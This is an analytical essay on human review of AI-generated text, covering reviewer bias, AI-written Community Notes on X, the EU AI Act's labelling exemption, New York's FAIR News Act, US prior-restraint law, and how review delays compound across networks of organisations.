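Reviewers can also be too suspicious. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people at West Point, the American military academy, and members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in the West Point sample and 3.9% in the public sample, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Reviewers who rejected correct information before release would hold back true claims.

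The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many approval systems also make refusing harder than approving, since approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation.

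In the pathology and West Point experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A reviewer checking text before release usually starts with the AI's finished version, which may make it harder to think independently. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. The pharmacist could read the trial and write down what it measured and in whom before opening the summary. She has to read the trial anyway, so this would add little time.

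The same research found that explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, although they help when checking the output is much easier than doing the task from scratch. A link to the sentence listing the trial's outcomes would probably help the pharmacist, while an AI-generated argument that the summary is correct might only make the summary more persuasive.

Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes an experiment in which MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried to direct reviewers' attention to likely mistakes. Participants used generative AI to write two executive summaries of company profiles. An experimental tool could highlight text in three colors: purple for words that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information, orange for statements that might be untrue, and blue for material from the prompt that the AI had left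 out.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all three kinds of highlighting, two kinds or none. They concluded that two kinds gave the best balance, because people examined the text more carefully and found more errors and omissions without taking much longer. Participants who benefited from the highlighting were no more likely to say that it had improved their accuracy. Renée Richardson Gosline, who worked on the experiment, takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot AI errors.

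The article gives neither a sample size nor the number of additional errors people found, so it is hard to know how much the tool helped. The blue highlighting is promising for the hospital because it could reveal a missing age limit if the prompt contained one. But reviewers might assume that unhighlighted text is safe, which could make any false statement the tool missed harder to catch.

### AI-written notes on X

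X has run a large approval process for AI-written text since September 2025, when it first let AI accounts propose Community Notes. As *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) recommends, AI and human notes enter the same pool, and human raters alone decide which ones the public sees.

Approval takes more than a simple majority. The algorithm uses raters' past votes to work out who tends to disagree with whom, and it favours notes that people on different sides find helpful. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings.

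The pharmacist's review relies on one qualified person, while X relies on several volunteer raters with different biases. The raters use pseudonyms and don't need any expertise in the subject. Using raters with different biases may be a good way to catch slanted wording, but ten people who know nothing about blood-pressure trials could all miss the same medical error.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 the largest AI note writer, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of approved ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. They work for SpaceXAI, which built the Community Writer.

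Software filters out most posts before any person sees a note. X's largest feed of possibly misleading posts supplied the Community Writer with about 683,000 posts in 28 days. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 9,000 posts that passed its filters, and raters approved notes on 946. Across the four feeds, approval rates per post ranged from 7.9% to 10.5%. Human writers averaged 10.4%, but that figure leaves out notes that too few people had rated, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

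For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters approved 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes tended to arrive later. The typical AI note received 22 ratings, against 51 for the typical human note, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

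The AI notes did better than the human notes in comparisons that allowed for this. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. When Li and Bakker used only the votes of people who had rated every note on a post, the average helpfulness score was 0.21 for the AI notes and 0.18 for the human notes.

Raters preferred the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but there is no sign that they found the AI notes more accurate than human notes. In ratings that were at least partly critical, raters tagged AI notes as "incorrect" 24.0% of the time and human notes 22.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

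Helpfulness ratings don't measure how many approved notes are wrong. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes predate the AI writers. There is also no matching figure for rejected notes, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the raters.

The Community Writer also uses models trained on past notes and ratings to produce notes that people will find helpful. This makes its notes more likely to be approved, but approval indicates accuracy only if raters can tell accurate notes from inaccurate ones. Any review process whose decisions are used to train the AI it controls will have this problem.

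Approval isn't always final. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes about health and politics were more likely to disappear than others. Some of these reversals probably corrected a bad approval, while others may only reflect who happened to vote later.

AI has made writing notes faster. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's surviving note came first 60% of the time. But people still have to vote on notes, so even a note that an AI drafted instantly would have to wait for approval. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that approved notes took a median of 6.2 hours, and an average of 21.7 hours, to go from writing to approval.

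The supply of ratings has barely grown. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), 1.59 times as many notes arrived in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by about 3%. Part of the fall in ratings per note is deliberate, because the Community Writer deletes notes that are doing badly after as few as three ratings. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, well before AI writers arrived, so AI isn't the only source of strain.

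The notes also come from fewer sources. Soon after the launch, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of the notes, according to Indicator, which raised the concern that this gives a lot of power to a very small group. If those accounts rely on similar models, they may make the same mistakes.

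### Ways to improve review

A workload cap is the most basic remedy, because the others all require reviewers to have time. Naito proposes limiting reviewers' total hours, for example to 100 a week across a patent office, and carrying unfinished work over to the next week. Long applications then use more of the limit than short ones. The cap protects the quality of each review, but the backlog grows if more work keeps arriving than the cap allows.

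Naito would make it harder to submit large amounts of material. A formula would score each submission on features that a computer can count, such as claims and pages, and multiply the results. With equal weights, an application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references would score eight. For submissions above a threshold, a verified person would have to spend time waiting, which an AI system can't do in bulk. Nobody has shown that the score predicts review time. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed figures, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone.

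X limits how many notes a writer can submit each day based on the writer's record. An AI account's score is the share of its notes that raters approved minus the share they rejected. An account with a score of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. This rewards accounts for discarding weak drafts before submitting them. A similar limit would suit the hospital only if the pharmacist's approvals were reliable, because careless approvals would raise the model's limit.

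When reviewers record their reasons, it is easier to detect those who approved something without checking it. A pharmacist reviewing a summary of a trial, for example, could note which page of the trial lists the outcomes and how old the participants were. An editor with 18 seconds per summary couldn't write such a note, and an auditor could verify it in a minute or two. General comments are less useful because AI can write them too. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference were written entirely by AI.

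If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. In practice, both may miss the same subtle omission, and the second may defer to the first unless the hospital hides the first reviewer's decision. Double review also halves the number of items a team can cover. With time for 80 checks and an error in every tenth item, a team would catch about 4.8 errors by reviewing 80 items once, but about 3.4 by reviewing 40 items twice. Double review therefore makes most sense for the riskiest material, such as summaries that mention doses.

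Sampling helps decide how much review the model needs. The hospital produces about 1,200 summaries a month. If the pharmacist properly checked 60 of them at random and found no errors, the error rate would probably be below 5%. That result might justify a lighter check on low-risk topics, but the sampling would not catch errors in the other 1,140 summaries.

Planting errors in the review queue can show how many a reviewer misses. Suppose the hospital adds 20 false summaries to the pharmacist's queue over several months, and she catches 12. If she caught 30 genuine errors in the same period, she probably missed about 20 more. The Wikipedia and Community Notes studies have no equivalent figure for what reviewers missed. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, including omissions, or the test would overstate how many errors she catches. The hospital would also have to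 remove every planted summary before it reached patients, and each one would take half an hour of the pharmacist's time away from real summaries.

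## Rules that require human approval, and the free-speech objection

A hospital can choose to have a pharmacist approve AI summaries before patients see them. Legislatures, courts and journals have also begun to write rules about human review that other people must follow. Such a rule can ban the release of AI text until a person approves it. It can instead reward approval, for example by exempting reviewed text from a warning label. Or it can hold people responsible for what they release and let them decide how carefully to check it.

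Publishers can opt out of human approval unless a rule forbids release without it. Such a rule also faces the most serious legal objection, at least in the United States, where courts are deeply suspicious of any law that makes people get permission before they publish.

### The European Union's label exemption

The EU's AI Act rewards approval. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and "a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for the publication of the content". Both conditions must hold. (There is a separate exception for police work.)

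The European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, and uses that authority in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, a cursory sign-off or merely having an editorial policy doesn't qualify. The guidelines aren't binding law, and the EU's courts could read the article differently.

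The hospital's pharmacist would meet this demanding standard, but an editor who approves 200 summaries an hour would not. The Commission also says that the exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, and that the public should be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

The provision would cover the hospital's summaries, since the Commission counts public health as a matter of public interest and gives the example of a lifestyle website's article on how various diets affect a disease. But a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user isn't "published", so the provision doesn't require anyone to review or label it. If thousands of patients each ask a chatbot about the blood-pressure trial, they could all read the same false claim about strokes without anyone having published it.

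Article 50(4) doesn't delay anything either. If the hospital's model writes forty summaries in a day and the pharmacist checks four, the hospital can publish all forty that evening, with labels on the thirty-six unchecked ones. The rule encourages review only to the extent that publishers dislike the label, and they have some reason to. Straight Arrow News' *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* cites a Gallup survey in which more than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if a news outlet disclosed that AI had helped to write it, while only 7% said they would trust it more.

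If a label harms publishers, it also gives them a reason to claim a review that never took place. An unlabelled article looks the same whether an expert spent half an hour reviewing it or nobody read it, so an inspector would have to ask for evidence of the review. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* leaves most enforcement to national authorities and gives maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Fines of that size could make false claims very risky, but only if the authorities investigate often enough to catch some.

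Readers may also infer too much from a missing label. It could mean that an expert checked the AI's work, or only that a person wrote the text, mistakes included, without AI. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a related problem in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Attaching warnings to some false headlines led people to judge the false headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate.

### New York's FAIR News Act

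Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) in July 2025. The bill would have required any news content that generative AI had created "in whole or in material part" to be reviewed before publication by a human worker with authority to "approve, deny, or modify" the AI's decisions. Approved content would still have needed a label.

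When Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic promoted the bill in February 2026, the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026) still described review by an employee with editorial control. The legislature passed the bill in June, 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

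Reports disagree about what New York passed. TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* lists both labels and safeguards for journalists' confidential sources. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reports that only labelling remained in the bill. The text of print B, which the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8451B* (2025) identifies as the active version, confirms the second account.

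| | As introduced | Print B, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Label on news substantially created by AI | Yes | Yes |
| No label if the content is eligible for copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Human review before publication | Yes | No |
| Disclosure to staff of how the employer uses AI | Yes | No |
| Safeguards for journalists' sources | Yes | No |
| Penalties | None in the bill | Injunctions, and fines of $1,000, then $5,000 |

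TheWrap's wording closely resembles the February statement, which may explain the mistake. *Assembly Bill A8962B* (New York State Senate, 2025) shows that the Assembly's version had kept its section on oversight longer than the Senate's, so for a time two different bills had the same name.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the act. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed no signature in early September, and she appears not to have decided since. On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill's "one-size-fits-all approach" and said it might conflict with free-speech protections because it also covered artistic work. That veto is a poor guide to her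 decision on the FAIR News Act, which is narrower but regulates the press, a group courts protect strongly.

The copyright exemption in print B can favour editors who rewrite AI-generated text over editors who only check it. American copyright law protects only what a human author has created. The US Copyright Office says that prompting an AI system doesn't normally make someone the author of the result, but that a person who creatively rearranges or modifies the result can get protection for that contribution. Suppose an editor checks every fact in an AI-written article, finds no errors and changes nothing. The article probably needs a label, because checking isn't authorship. If a less careful editor reorganises the article and rewrites half of it without checking anything, it may qualify for copyright and escape the label. Under the Commission's guidelines, the careful editor's work counts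 as review, and the careless editor would probably not get the exemption.

Newsrooms might also struggle to tell when AI has "substantially" created an article. Hilke Schellman, who teaches journalism at New York University, asked the Ethics and Journalism Initiative whether polishing grammar is allowed and research isn't. *New York Legislature Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated News* (Cox, 2026), for example, ends with a note disclosing that Robert Cox directed and edited it with help from AI tools. The act would require the notice at the top if that help was substantial and the article isn't eligible for copyright.

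The act may have the least effect on the worst offenders. According to Straight Arrow News, two days after Fahy introduced the bill, a content farm called National Today published an apparently AI-written article claiming that New York had already passed it and that it was in force. Anyone who looked up the bill would have caught the error, so the review requirement would have helped if the site had followed it. But a site that publishes such false claims may not comply.

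### Wikipedia, journals and courts

English Wikipedia has moved towards forbidding unreviewed AI text, although it usually enforces the rule after the text is published. In August 2025, its editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that a language model had written it and nobody had checked it. These signs include nonexistent references and phrases addressed to the person who typed the prompt. In March 2026, editors adopted a broader rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for copy-editing one's own writing and for translation.

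The 2025 rule depends on visible evidence of carelessness, so a fluent page with real references and a misreported trial would escape it.

Science publishing relies mainly on making authors accountable. arXiv holds authors fully responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it, and doesn't let them list an AI tool as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes the same position because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy. These rules prevent authors from blaming the software afterwards, but they don't guarantee that anyone has checked a paper.

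arXiv also has a gate for some papers. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv introduced this because language models had made such papers easy to produce in large numbers, but the rule applies to human-written papers too. Moderators therefore don't have to work out who or what wrote each one. The disadvantage is that a careful human author now waits as long as everyone else, and that arXiv has passed the work to peer reviewers who were already busy.

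American courts held lawyers responsible for what they filed long before generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers $5,000 under this rule. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, went further and required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person would check the AI's language against a reliable legal source. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule for its own cases but rejected it in 2024.

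The 1,600 cases in Damien Charlotin's database show that holding people answerable doesn't stop every invented citation, but they can't show how many it has prevented. Answerability is also unusually likely to work on lawyers, because they sign their filings, can lose their licences and face opponents who benefit from finding mistakes, none of which applies to an anonymous health website.

### Prior restraint

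In American law, an order that stops speech before it reaches an audience is called a *prior restraint*. Suspicion of such orders goes back to England, where printers needed an official licence until 1695. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper, though it allowed for rare exceptions, such as orders against publishing the sailing dates of troopships. Since then, governments have usually had to rely on penalties after publication, and the Court presumes that a prior restraint is unconstitutional.

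There are reasons to treat an order blocking publication as worse than a later penalty, even though both can silence people. One reason is that the public never sees what a censor stopped and so can't judge whether the censor was right. Another is that the speaker suffers from any delay. If an official does nothing for six months, the article stays unpublished, and a story about an election may be worthless by then. The European Court of Human Rights, which doesn't ban prior restraints outright, made the same point about delay in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), calling news "a perishable commodity".

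*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the leading case on how a licensing system must work. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him for skipping the procedure. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that "the censor's business is to censor", so a board may care less about free expression than a court would. In the only reported Maryland case that showed how long an appeal took, the film took six months to win.

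The Court required three safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it does.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Together they would defeat most of the purpose of a state approval gate for AI text. The hospital's gate holds back a summary until someone confirms it is correct. Under *Freedman*, the state would have to show that the summary was unprotected speech, and showing that it was wrong wouldn't be enough. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, the Court refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. The government has more power over misleading advertisements, so it could act against a drug company that made the claim about strokes to sell the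 drug.

The time limit matters even more when reviewers are overloaded. A state office that can check only 80 of each day's 100 claims can't keep the other 20 waiting indefinitely, so it must release them or sue over claims that nobody has read. It would probably release them, and the approval requirement would then work like a minimum delay for a fifth of the claims.

Even with these safeguards, the system might be unconstitutional. *Freedman* was about screening films for obscenity, and the Court has never approved a general licensing scheme for news or science.

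### Who runs the gate

The First Amendment restricts the government, so an editor who turns down an article isn't imposing a prior restraint in the legal sense. The amendment also protects the editor's choice. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. A private hospital that refuses to publish an unchecked summary makes the same kind of choice about its own site.

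As introduced, the FAIR News Act fell between these cases because it would have required newspapers to get human approval before publication but let their own staff give it. No official would have read an article or decided whether it was true. That removes most of the danger in *Freedman*, and a one-person newsletter might have satisfied the bill by having its owner review the text. But publishing without that review would still have been illegal. *Tornillo* makes it doubtful that a legislature can tell a newsroom how to reach its editorial decisions, and critics could have used it to make a strong case against the bill.

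The version that passed raises a different objection, that it compels newspapers to say something. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the label would force news organisations to adopt the government's preferred message in a public controversy. Diane Kennedy, who heads the New York News Publishers Association, complained to Straight Arrow News that an accurate story would have to carry a label suggesting that it lacked credibility. Fahy answers that readers have a right to know when AI has generated what they are reading. The label would state a fact, but given the Gallup result, Kennedy is probably right that many readers would take it to mean the story is less credible.

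Rottman also worries that courts could halt publication under the act. The New York State Senate's text of Print B lets a judge forbid further violations without proof that anyone was harmed. Since the violation is a missing label, a newspaper could normally comply by adding one line. The danger is greater when a newspaper disputes that AI substantially created an article, because it might have to choose between printing a label it considers false and waiting for a judge. This restraint is much smaller than the one in *Near*, but a hostile attorney general could still use it to harass a critic.

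A private platform can also require human approval for posts without violating the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's choices about which posts to show in its main feeds as protected editorial activity. Such a rule may still have a larger practical effect than any newspaper's refusal to publish. If a site with a billion users held every AI-assisted post for approval, people could post elsewhere while they waited, but they would lose most of their audience.

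A platform's approval rule can also become a government rule if officials control it through threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it disliked and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court treated the practice as censorship. A government that privately pressed platforms to hold AI-generated text about a war or an epidemic would face the same objection.

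### Friction as a neutral rule

Governments can regulate when, where and how people speak without licensing what they say. A city can ban loudspeakers at night, for example, or require a permit for a large march. American courts uphold these *time, place and manner* rules if they are neutral about content, are narrowly tailored to an important public interest and leave people ample other ways to communicate. *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), by the legal scholars Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch, argues that governments could require friction in digital systems on the same basis.

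The argument works well for a government-required version of WhatsApp's forwarding limit, because the limit applies regardless of a message's content. It works badly for an approval requirement, because an approver who decides whether a summary is accurate has to judge its content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court excused a city's permit system from *Freedman*'s safeguards because park officials weren't judging what people planned to say, whereas a person who approves or rejects medical claims is mainly judging content.

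A latency floor is easier to defend, but a floor for AI text alone is harder to defend than one for all text. Suppose a law delayed every AI-written post about health by 24 hours. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court held that a law is content-based if it treats speech differently according to its topic, so the word "health" would probably bring much stricter scrutiny. The terms "news" and "matters of public interest" might cause similar trouble in an American law.

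Lawmakers could delay all AI-written posts, whatever their topic. Such a rule would distinguish between posts by how people made them, much as a noise rule treats a loudspeaker differently from a human voice. Two identical paragraphs would face different delays if one was typed and the other generated. Courts also consider the government's reason for a rule that looks neutral, and if the reason is that AI posts are more often false, the government is concerned with content. Volume would be a better reason. A delay or cap for any account that posts more than a certain number of items an hour would catch most automated floods, and no one would have to determine who wrote them. arXiv's rule for review articles similarly avoids the question of authorship.

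Supporters of a special rule for AI might reply that software has no right to free speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But when a newspaper publishes an AI-written article, the newspaper is speaking, and its readers have an interest in reading it. A person who uses AI to draft a letter to voters has an even stronger claim to protection.

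To satisfy narrow tailoring, a government would also have to explain how a 24-hour wait reduces harm if nobody checks posts during it. If it employed people to check them and block the false ones, it would be running an approval gate again. In the most defensible version, the law sets the delay, and independent fact-checkers with no power to block anything use the time to prepare a reply. Urgent news is still a problem, because someone with a flood warning or a last-minute response to an election smear has no adequate alternative if every large platform must hold the message until the next day.

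### Favouring established voices

When information needs human approval, reviewers decide whose claims get through, and they tend to trust people they have heard of. Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested this in *Nobel and Novice* (2022). They sent reviewers the same finance paper but varied which author's name, if any, appeared on it. Of the reviewers who saw only a little-known researcher's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only the name of his co-author, a Nobel laureate. Because the paper was the same, much of the difference must have come from the name.

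Rules on AI text may increase this advantage. Under the European Commission's guidelines, media companies can use their existing editorial processes and standards to qualify for the exemption from labelling. This is reasonable, since a newspaper with fact-checkers probably does check more. But a small patients' group without an expert would have to label an accurate AI-assisted article, while a large publisher could release a similar one unlabelled. The small group could still publish immediately, so the EU's rule is much less restrictive than one that kept the article offline.

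A rule for AI text also needs a way to identify it. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but a platform that relied on one with this fault would hold back human writing by people who already find it harder to get published. Many non-native speakers also have good reason to use AI to improve their English, so even a perfect detector would make them wait more often than native speakers.

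This argument for having no gate isn't decisive. Without one, ranking algorithms still determine what most people see, and whoever can produce the most text has an advantage. On X, where anyone can propose a note and all notes go through the same rating process, eight AI accounts came to write half of the notes. Newcomers may also lose out without a reviewer, because readers who can't check a flood of text may rely on names they know.

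The better response is to limit the gatekeeper's discretion. Reviewers can work without seeing the author's name, as they do at many journals, although the author's identity sometimes helps show whether the evidence is real. Private organisations can also adopt safeguards like those in *Freedman*, even though it doesn't bind them. A platform or health site could make the reviewer give a specific reason for refusing a claim, set a deadline for the decision and let someone else hear an appeal. It would still have to decide what happens to a claim when the deadline passes, and rejecting it by default would do most harm to authors whose work reviewers leave until last.

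## What slowing information costs in a network

Premise 4 is that a hold prevents more harm by stopping errors than it causes by delaying true claims. A day's delay at one hospital may do little harm, but information often passes through several organisations before it reaches the people who need it. If each has its own hold, the delays add up.

### Six holds in a row

Suppose researchers discover that a common blood-pressure drug is dangerous when people take it with a certain antibiotic. The warning passes from their university through a medical news service, a national health agency, a regional authority and a hospital to a patients' charity. Each of the six organisations holds it for one day. No single hold seems excessive, but patients read the warning six days late.

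Suppose the university named the wrong antibiotic, and a reader of the charity's page points this out on day 6. If the correction has to pass through the same six holds, it reaches patients on day 12. By then they have had the wrong name for six days, and some may have kept taking the dangerous combination.

Noticing the error sooner shortens the time patients see it but does not stop them seeing it, because the correction travels no faster than the error. If the university spots its mistake on day 2, the correction stays two days behind the original at every step, and patients see the wrong name for two days. If the organisations passed corrections on immediately, this one would reach the national agency before the agency released the original, and no patient would see the error.

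Each extra hold also adds less protection than the one before. If every organisation finds half of the errors that reach it, the first stops 50 of every 100 errors and the sixth stops fewer than two, but each delays every true message by a day. The organisations could save time by passing on a record of who checked what.

### A faster route for corrections

Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018 showed how much a slow correction matters. The state's emergency management agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send the same phones a correction. A Federal Communications Commission investigation found that the agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert. The agency then required two people to approve a missile alert, but prepared a cancellation message that it could send within seconds.

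But a fast route for corrections can be abused. During a real attack, a false cancellation would be far more dangerous than a false alarm. A drug company could "correct" a true warning about its product, or someone could impersonate the researchers who issued it. A publisher could label ordinary articles as corrections to skip the queue, and a model that writes forty summaries a day could write forty "corrected" versions. Exempting warnings creates the same problem, because almost any health claim can be phrased as a warning.

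A route for passing on corrections immediately is harder to abuse if organisations can use it only for notices that come from the original source and only mark a claim as in doubt. The replacement text would wait for review. In the antibiotic example, patients would learn at once that the name might be wrong, and get the right name later. A false notice could still discredit a true warning for a few days, so someone would have to review these notices soon after they went out.

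Some models of corrections ignore the time a correction takes to spread. In *Two-stage Information Spreading Evolution on The Control Role of Announcements*, Ren, Nian and Yang (2024) simulate a message that spreads through a social network until an authority announces whether it is true. The announcement changes every user's confidence at the same moment. That assumption may suit an alert sent to every phone in a state, but not a correction that has to pass through six organisations.

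### How old the latest information is

Delay matters most for information that goes out of date, such as the height of a river or the number of free hospital beds. Researchers who study communication networks measure how out of date a recipient's information is, or its *staleness*, by its *age of information*, the time since someone produced the recipient's newest update. If an engineer writes a river report at noon and residents receive it at 2 p.m., the report is two hours old when it arrives. By 5 p.m. their information is five hours old, unless a newer report has arrived.

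Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser worked out the average age for a simple queue in *Real-Time Status* (2012). Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, give the formula in a survey of the field:

average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

Applied to a review desk, μ is the number of updates that one reviewer can check per hour, and ρ is the load, meaning the number that arrive per hour divided by μ. The reviewer takes updates in order, and both arrivals and checking times are random. If each check takes an hour on average, the formula gives these results:

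| Load | Updates arriving per day | Average time in review | Average age of readers' latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.1 hours | 11.0 hours |
| 25% | 6.0 | 1.3 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 53% | 12.7 | 2.1 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 80% | 19.2 | 5.0 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 95% | 22.8 | 20.0 hours | 20.1 hours |

At 10% load, an update gets through review in just over an hour, but a new one arrives only about every ten hours, so readers usually have an old one. At 95% load, updates arrive almost hourly, but each spends most of a day in the queue. The term 1/ρ represents the gaps between updates, and ρ²/(1 − ρ) represents the effect of the queue. Age is lowest at about 53% load. Above that, sending updates more often adds more age through queueing than it removes by shortening the gaps.

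At 53% load, the reviewer is idle 47% of the time, which a manager might mistake for waste. Any load between 40% and 65% keeps the average age within about 8% of its minimum, so the load doesn't have to be exactly 53%. Above 100%, as in Orban's permit office, the queue and the age both grow without limit.

A desk can reduce the average age of its information by letting a newer river report replace any older one that is still waiting. At 95% load, this cuts the average from 20.1 hours to 2.4. *The Age of Information* (2016) explains that the newest update can make older ones unnecessary, as long as it describes the whole current situation. If the reviewer instead asked for a fresh report after finishing each check, the average would fall to two hours.

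Replacement suits bulletins about a single changing situation. It wouldn't work for the hospital's research summaries, because a summary of a diabetes trial can't replace one about blood pressure. The formula also treats review purely as a delay and assumes the reviewer passes every update, so it doesn't measure how many errors the desk catches.

A latency floor adds its full length to these ages. With a 24-hour floor after review, the best average in the table rises from 3.5 hours to 27.5, and spare capacity cannot bring it below 24.

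The harm from delay depends on how fast the situation changes. Yates and colleagues point out that the harm from old information need not rise steadily with its age. For some stable systems, the error from using an old reading levels off, while for unstable ones it grows exponentially. A day-old summary of a twelve-week drug trial is nearly as good as a fresh one, but a day-old report on a rising river may send people onto a flooded road.

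### Delay and agreement

Organisations that exchange information also react to one another, and delay can make those reactions unstable. Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray studied this in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). In their model, each agent, which could be a sensor or a vehicle, holds a number and continually moves it towards its neighbours' numbers. If every message takes the same time τ to arrive and links work in both directions, the agents settle on the average of their starting numbers only if

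τ < π / (2λ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's *Laplacian*, a table of the links between agents. The diagonal lists each agent's number of links, and −1 marks each linked pair. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the network reacts to one pattern of disagreement, and λ measures the strongest of these reactions.

Imagine two agencies that predict a flood of two metres and four metres. Their Laplacian is

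| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 1 | −1 |
| Agency B | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2, so the limit is π/4, or about 0.79. Suppose each agency moves its prediction toward the other's at a daily rate equal to the gap between them, so a two-metre gap makes each move at two metres a day. With no delay, they settle on three metres. If the delay exceeds 0.79 days, or about 19 hours, each keeps reacting to a gap that has already closed, so the predictions pass each other and the swings grow. At exactly the limit, as *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) notes, the predictions go back and forth indefinitely.

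The limit is shorter in networks with a hub. If one central agency exchanges predictions with nine others, λ is 10 and the limit falls below four hours. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber et al., 2007) warns that such networks are fragile for this reason. The agencies could compensate by adjusting more slowly, since halving the speed of every adjustment doubles the delay they can tolerate.

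This result is a weak argument against holding back articles or medical summaries, because the model describes averaging rather than human belief. People check evidence, distrust some sources and refuse to change their minds, while the agents can only move towards their neighbours. The agents also have no way to recognise the truth, so if the agency predicting four metres is right, agreement makes its prediction worse.

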